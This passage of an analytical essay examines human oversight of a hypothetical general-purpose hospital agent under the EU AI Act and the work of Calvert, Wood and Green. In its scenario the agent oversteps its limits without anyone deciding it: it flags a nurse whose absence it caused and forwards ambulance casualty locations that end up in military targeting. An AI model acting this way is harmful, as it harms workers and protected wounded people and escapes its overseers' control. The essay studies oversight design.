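- It sends the 14 locations to a military operations cell, which shares them with a unit choosing targets.

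| Act | Main rules | Who can stop it | Who can judge it | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves shifts and flags a nurse | Employment and data protection law | Ward manager or personnel office | A manager who knows the ward and has heard the nurse's account | The hospital, as her employer |
| Renews apixaban | Law on prescribing, licensing and medical devices | Doctor, pharmacist or patient | A doctor or pharmacist who has the patient's records | The prescriber and the hospital, perhaps also the software's maker |
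| Sends casualty locations | International humanitarian law, military orders and medical confidentiality | The hospital, before the list leaves; afterwards only the military | An intelligence officer who knows why the crews made the list, with a legal adviser | The commander who approves an attack, and the state |

No one is competent to judge all three acts. The person on duty at night may be an IT technician, who can switch off the agent but can't tell whether any of them was a mistake.

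The disciplinary flag could easily mislead a reviewer, although it looks like the simplest of the three. The attendance record shows three absences, but the agent caused the third by moving the shift at short notice. A manager will learn this only if he asks the nurse or sees the agent's earlier actions next to the flag. The prescription is easier to check, because a pharmacist can look at the patient's blood tests and other drugs before dispensing it.

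The casualty list is the most dangerous of the three, and probably the least likely to get any review. It passes through all three areas of law in a few hours:

1. Ambulance crews record the locations so that they can bring in the wounded. This is medical information.
2. The agent uses the list to predict admissions and change shifts, so the list now affects nurses' working conditions.
3. The agent sends the list to the operations cell so that the army's own forces won't hit the ambulances. This is a sensible precaution.
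4. The targeting unit's software treats a cluster of casualties as a sign that enemy troops are close by, and moves those places up its list of possible targets.

The agent has permission for each step it takes, and its harness confirms that it may send a spreadsheet to that address. Nobody has decided to use ambulance records to choose targets. The officer who approves a strike sees a location with a high score and has no reason to think the location came from a hospital's records.

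Some of the people at those locations may be wounded enemy soldiers, whom the law of war forbids anyone to attack. The hospital could also lose its own protection. Under the Geneva Conventions, this can happen to a medical unit if people use it for acts harmful to the enemy outside its humanitarian duties. Regularly supplying a targeting unit might count as such an act, although the enemy would normally have to warn the hospital before attacking.

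A label that stays attached to the data would help. If the list were labelled "medical evacuation only", and the targeting software rejected data with that label, the fourth step would fail. EU data protection law has a similar principle, under which an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one. But it doesn't cover activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national defence, where this list ends up.

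### How the EU AI Act divides the agent

The EU's AI Act comes closer than most laws to covering all of these tasks, because it applies across industries. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires their providers (the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's relevant limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and make it "come to a halt in a safe state". These requirements cover much of the first two questions.

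The 2021 draft of the Act was weaker. Crootof and colleagues used it as an example of how not to regulate, because it made nobody responsible for the human and the machine together. The draft required providers to build a system that people could oversee, but it required users only to follow the instruction manual. They didn't have to train the overseer, give her authority or arrange her working hours so she could stay alert. The final Act fixes part of this. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It still doesn't limit how many cases a person may review or require anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches.

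In the hospital, the Act would treat the agent's three actions differently. Software that evaluates workers' behaviour or helps decide on dismissals is high-risk, so the disciplinary flag would almost certainly qualify. The shift changes might not, because software that allocates work is high-risk only if it does so based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and the agent moved the nurses because of patient numbers. Software that renews prescriptions would probably be high-risk too, but under a separate rule, which applies only if the software is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale.

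The Act doesn't apply to AI systems to the extent that they are used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes. The hospital's agent also does civilian work, so its developer couldn't avoid the Act by calling it a military product. But the use of the casualty list in targeting would most likely be exempt. An inspector could therefore examine how the agent treats nurses but have no power to examine how the operations cell uses the list. It is unclear how regulators would separate the agent's civilian and military uses when both share one memory and one set of logs.

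The right to an explanation also covers only some of these tasks. Article 86 lets people ask an organisation to explain the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them, but only for the high-risk uses listed in one annex to the Act. That list includes employment but not medical devices. The nurse could therefore use this right, but the patient would have to rely on medical law, and the people at the 14 locations would have no comparable right.

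#### Who changed the purpose?

Much of the Act depends on a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider states in instructions and advertising. This works well for products such as X-ray classifiers. But the developer of a general-purpose agent might state that it is intended for office work and prohibit its use in medicine or personnel decisions.

If the hospital used the agent for those tasks anyway, it could legally become the provider. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that organisations take on provider-level obligations if they repurpose another company's system for a high-risk use. The hospital would then have to manage the system's risks, write its technical documentation and have it assessed, so its managers have good reason to read the terms of use. These obligations are fair if the managers deliberately turned office software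 into a disciplinary tool.

But the rule assumes that a person chose the new use. Suppose the managers only told the agent to keep the wards staffed, and it worked out that scoring nurses' reliability would help. The hospital might become the provider of a high-risk system without anyone there knowing, so it could hardly complete an assessment before the new use began. The only practical solution is to block the agent from tools and data that would allow a high-risk use, and to treat every new connection as a possible change of purpose.

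#### Delays until 2027 and 2028

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The rules for systems embedded in products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

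If those dates hold, the Act's oversight duties will apply to the nurse's disciplinary flag eight months before they apply to the patient's prescription, even though the same agent produced both. Existing law on data protection and medical devices fills some of the gap. The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models already apply, but they concern the model and not what a particular hospital does with it.

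### Seven requirements, one agent

The rules for weapons, medicine and work contain seven requirements that someone might try to apply to the hospital's agent. Each depends on assumptions that may not hold for a general-purpose agent.

| Requirement | What it presupposes | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Halt on command | Somebody notices in time, and the command reaches every part of the system | With changes: people need to halt each task separately |
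| Safe state | Somebody knows in advance which condition is harmless | With changes: each task needs its own |
| Bounded time and area | The system acts in a definable place and period | Time transfers intact; "area" becomes tools, data and recipients |
| Approval of each act | Few acts, and an approver who can judge them | Fails as a general rule; works for a few serious acts |
| Competent, licensed supervisor | One profession covers the work | Fails for the whole agent; works for each task |
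| Named responsible person | That person can control what they answer for | With changes: somebody must also answer for the links between tasks |
| Affected person's right to contest | The person knows about the decision and can still change the result | With changes for patients and workers; fails for people under attack |

#### Stopping it

A single off switch would stop too much. If a nurse presses it because the agent has sent medical data to the military, she also halts its work on prescriptions and staffing. People will therefore hesitate to use the switch, and managers may restrict who can reach it. Separate switches would avoid this. A factory lets anyone near a machine stop it, and a hospital could let any employee pause data sharing while the rest of the agent keeps working. The command must also reach any sub-agents, and the military operations cell if it already has the data.

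The right step after the stop depends on the task. For staffing, the hospital can return to the last published rota, which people already know. The patient needs a short supply of apixaban and a call from a doctor, because stopping the drug suddenly can raise her risk of a stroke. The casualty list is harder because, if the hospital stops sending updates, the army may rely on old locations and fire on a place where an ambulance has just arrived. The operations cell would have to treat the list as expired and confirm ambulance positions by radio.

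Handing control back to people isn't automatically safe either, so a fallback needs as much testing as the automation it replaces. Crootof and colleagues describe the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, whose captain distrusted an unreliable new navigation system and used it in manual mode. He didn't know that manual mode removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control without realising it. The ship collided with another vessel in 2017, and ten sailors died.

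Time limits are the easiest requirement to transfer. Permission to share casualty locations could expire after six hours, just as permission for an attack can. A boundary on a map does little to restrict software, so an agent instead needs limits on which tools it can use, which records it can read and who can receive them. These limits also have to apply to any program that receives the data, because the agent stayed within its own permissions and the harm came from what the next program did with the list.

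#### Deciding

Requiring approval for every act fails for the hospital's agent for the same reasons as for an office agent, and also because no single approver has the right knowledge. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* distinguishes people who only monitor a system, people who act once at the end, and people who exchange information with it throughout. British and EU law concentrates on some of these arrangements, which may not achieve what lawmakers want. The officer who approves a strike acts once, at the end, but if he took part earlier, he could ask where the list came from.

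Random checks are a poor substitute for approving sensitive actions in advance. If a hospital's agent takes 1,000 actions a day, two of which send data to the military, reviewers who check 50 at random have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing at least one of those transfers. The hospital would do far better to hold every transfer to the military for approval and check routine rota changes only occasionally.

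The requirement for a licensed supervisor also fails if it means one person for the whole agent. A doctor's licence shows that she can judge a prescription, but not that she understands employment law or military targeting. Medicine does have a good model for dividing the work, because trainee doctors earn independence one task at a time. The agent could likewise earn permission to renew antihistamines but not blood thinners, and writing good staff rotas would not count towards either. Each task would have its own supervisor, and the agent would have to pass each case to the right one.

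That last step is a weak point, because if the agent classifies the casualty list as a staffing matter, the wrong supervisor will review it. The harness should therefore route an action by the data it contains and where the data will go, regardless of how the agent classifies it.

#### Answering for it

Naming one person for each task is easy, but the failure in the hospital example occurs between tasks. The head of nursing can be responsible for the rota and the chief pharmacist for the prescriptions. Somebody must also be responsible for which tasks may share information, and must be able to refuse a connection. In a military hospital, that person may be a medical officer of lower rank than the commander requesting the data. Naming her would achieve little unless the armed forces gave her a power of refusal that a commander couldn't simply override, and some would resist that in wartime.

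Naming a person helps the people the agent harms only if that person could have prevented the harm. After the *McCain* collision, the Navy charged the captain with homicide, while nobody who had developed or deployed the navigation system faced any known consequences.

The right to contest works best for the nurse. She can explain that she was asleep, and the hospital can remove the flag. For this to be fair, the hospital must tell her that the agent moved her shift, and it should not punish her during the review. The patient instead needs to know that software renewed her prescription, and to be able to speak to a doctor before she takes the next pill.

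The right to contest a decision is no use to someone at one of the 14 locations. He doesn't know about the list, and he may be dead before he could object. A legal adviser could argue against the strike on his behalf, and the state could investigate and compensate his family afterwards, which would be worthwhile but wouldn't give him any say. This is the clearest reason not to treat a right to contest as a general solution for AI agents, or to assume that an agent is safe for military work because its civilian users can complain about it.

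### Can one idea of control cover everything?

Some researchers think a single account of meaningful human control could cover all these settings. The most developed attempt is Calvert's *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025). Calvert reviewed work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, compared meaningful human control with five related concepts, and derived nine principles, including the tracking and tracing conditions, backup arrangements in case control fails, and the involvement of a wide range of people in design.

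His framework arranges people by their distance from the machine. The user and any remote supervisor are closest, followed by designers and trainers, then regulators and society as a whole. Control can improve at each distance, since users learn from experience, designers release updates and regulators change the rules. To adapt the framework to a new field, an organisation identifies that field's constraints, adds its own decision points and safeguards, and checks the result with the people involved.

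This would be useful in the hospital. Drawing the diagram for the agent would show that a ward manager, a pharmacist, an IT department, a commander and a distant software company each had partial control over it. It might also show that none of them controlled the path from the ambulance to the targeting unit. But the framework mainly identifies whom to ask. Calvert accepts that the details of how people and machines share control are too specific to each application to generalise.

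The three fields he reviewed also do not include employment, and the worker who wants to overturn a decision has no definite place in the diagram. He writes that healthcare always has a clear human controller in charge of a support system, but Utah's plan for prescriptions without individual review already calls that into question. The paper illustrates the framework with AI diagnosis but does not test it on a working system.

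Wood (2026), writing mainly about weapons, objects to the narrower and more demanding idea that meaningful control requires a human to supervise each attack. He argues that this requirement would be a "ban in disguise" on autonomous weapons and would also rule out missile defences that militaries have used for decades. It might even rule out ordinary weapons that scatter several warheads over an area, because nobody can foresee exactly what each one will hit.

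Wood thinks people can have control through limits they set beforehand. Suppose an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users could keep it away from building sites, or launch it at night, when bulldozers are unlikely to be in use. They could also require matching readings from several sensors before it fires. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks people need to be in the policy loop but not necessarily in the firing loop.

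He also rejects the claim that a system must track its user's moral reasons. A thermostat can't detect that a visiting colleague will fall ill in a cold room. If its owner forgets to turn up the heating, he has failed his colleague, but he still controls the thermostat. Similarly, someone who fires blindly into the air controls his gun, even though he is using it with gross negligence.

This argument is convincing but limited. It's clearer to ask separately whether people control the agent and whether they use it fairly.

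But control in Wood's sense is then only a first step. The hospital example shows that the fields differ in more than the amount of danger, because a patient has a right to refuse and a worker has a right to reply. This undermines Wood's suggestion that methods good enough for war may be at least as acceptable in fields such as healthcare, which are no more dangerous. Careful limits on time and place can make a strike lawful without the target's agreement, but they can't make it lawful to operate on a conscious adult who hasn't agreed.

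Wood's conditions would also exclude many general-purpose agents. He requires that users understand a system well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and he rules out systems that learn in the field. An agent with a lasting memory changes its behaviour as it works, even if its model stays the same. The hospital's agent used a list in a way that nobody had planned. It could meet Wood's standard only if its managers restricted it to a few well-understood tasks, but much of the appeal of a general-purpose agent is that people don't have to restrict it like this.

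Wood's other distinction may be more useful here. It separates "will-extending" systems, which carry out what a person has already decided, from "will-offloading" systems, which lead people to hand over the decision itself. His main example of the second kind is software that recommends targets, which he thinks can be more hazardous than an autonomous weapon even though a human approves every strike. One agent can be both kinds of system. It extends the head of nursing's will when it fills a rota by rules she wrote, but if it recommends disciplining a nurse, a busy manager may simply defer to it.

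Pakistan's and Norway's delegates at the UN talks would reply to Wood that a careful plan can become wrong after launch. Wood accepts that longer gaps call for more precautions. For an agent that runs for months, that probably means someone must regularly renew its permissions after seeing what it has been doing.

### Can the law rely on human overseers?

Calvert and Wood both assume that people can exercise control if the arrangement is well designed. Ben Green doubts that lawmakers should rely on this. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examines 41 policies and finds two flaws. People are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect. The policies also make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because a human reviewer makes them look safe. When something goes wrong, blame shifts from those who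 chose the software to front-line staff.

Green would put the main burden on institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and give evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency adopted it. So before the agent starts producing disciplinary flags, the hospital's managers would have to show that a ward manager can spot an unfair one.

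Crootof and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see that an algorithm lacks some human ability, add a person who has it, and expect to get the best of both. But the combination creates problems of its own. American doctors who prescribe opioids, for example, may have to consult software that scores a patient's risk of misuse. Its maker says the score shouldn't replace the doctor's judgment. But a doctor who overrules it may risk prosecution for overprescribing, so in practice she isn't free to rely on her own judgment.

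Crootof and colleagues propose regulating the person, the machine and the organisation together, as American law already does to some extent for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. Rules in those industries cover screens and controls, training, staffing and what happens when equipment fails. Such heavy regulation is expensive, and they acknowledge that it may be harder to justify where failures don't kill people. They also say no single rule will suit every field.

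In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) questions why lawmakers keep requiring a human in the loop when significant evidence shows that automation works well in areas such as healthcare, transport and workplace safety. If the software is better, a mandatory reviewer may only add mistakes. For routine dosing, the insulin trials support her view. But average accuracy settles the matter only when people want the human there for accuracy. The nurse, for example, has a claim to be heard even if the software is usually right about absences.

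The other reply is that human reviewers sometimes catch errors. Gupta (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, summarises a study of an American child-welfare hotline, where a technical fault caused software to show staff some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong. They didn't know about the fault, but they could compare the score with the caller's account and other records. The study covers only one workplace, and the staff were experienced, but it is better evidence than a laboratory test because the decisions were real.

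The study is compatible with Green's argument, which is only against assuming that oversight works. The study also helps predict where review would succeed in the hospital. The pharmacist can consult blood tests, and the ward manager can phone the nurse. The targeting officer has only the agent's list and a score based on it, so his approval adds very little.

Green's proposal is hard to apply to general-purpose agents. A public review can examine a program that scores benefit claims because the program will do the same thing next year, but an agent may acquire a new use whenever someone types an instruction. Reviewing every use in public would be impossible, and reviewing the agent only once would approve almost anything. Each connection an agent makes between systems probably needs approval instead. A hospital could publicly justify letting an agent read ambulance records, and separately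 justify letting it write to the army, but block any link between the two until someone had made the case for it. This would delay some useful ideas, including the one about protecting ambulances. In an emergency, a duty officer who knew that a link would connect a hospital to a weapon could approve it for a few hours.
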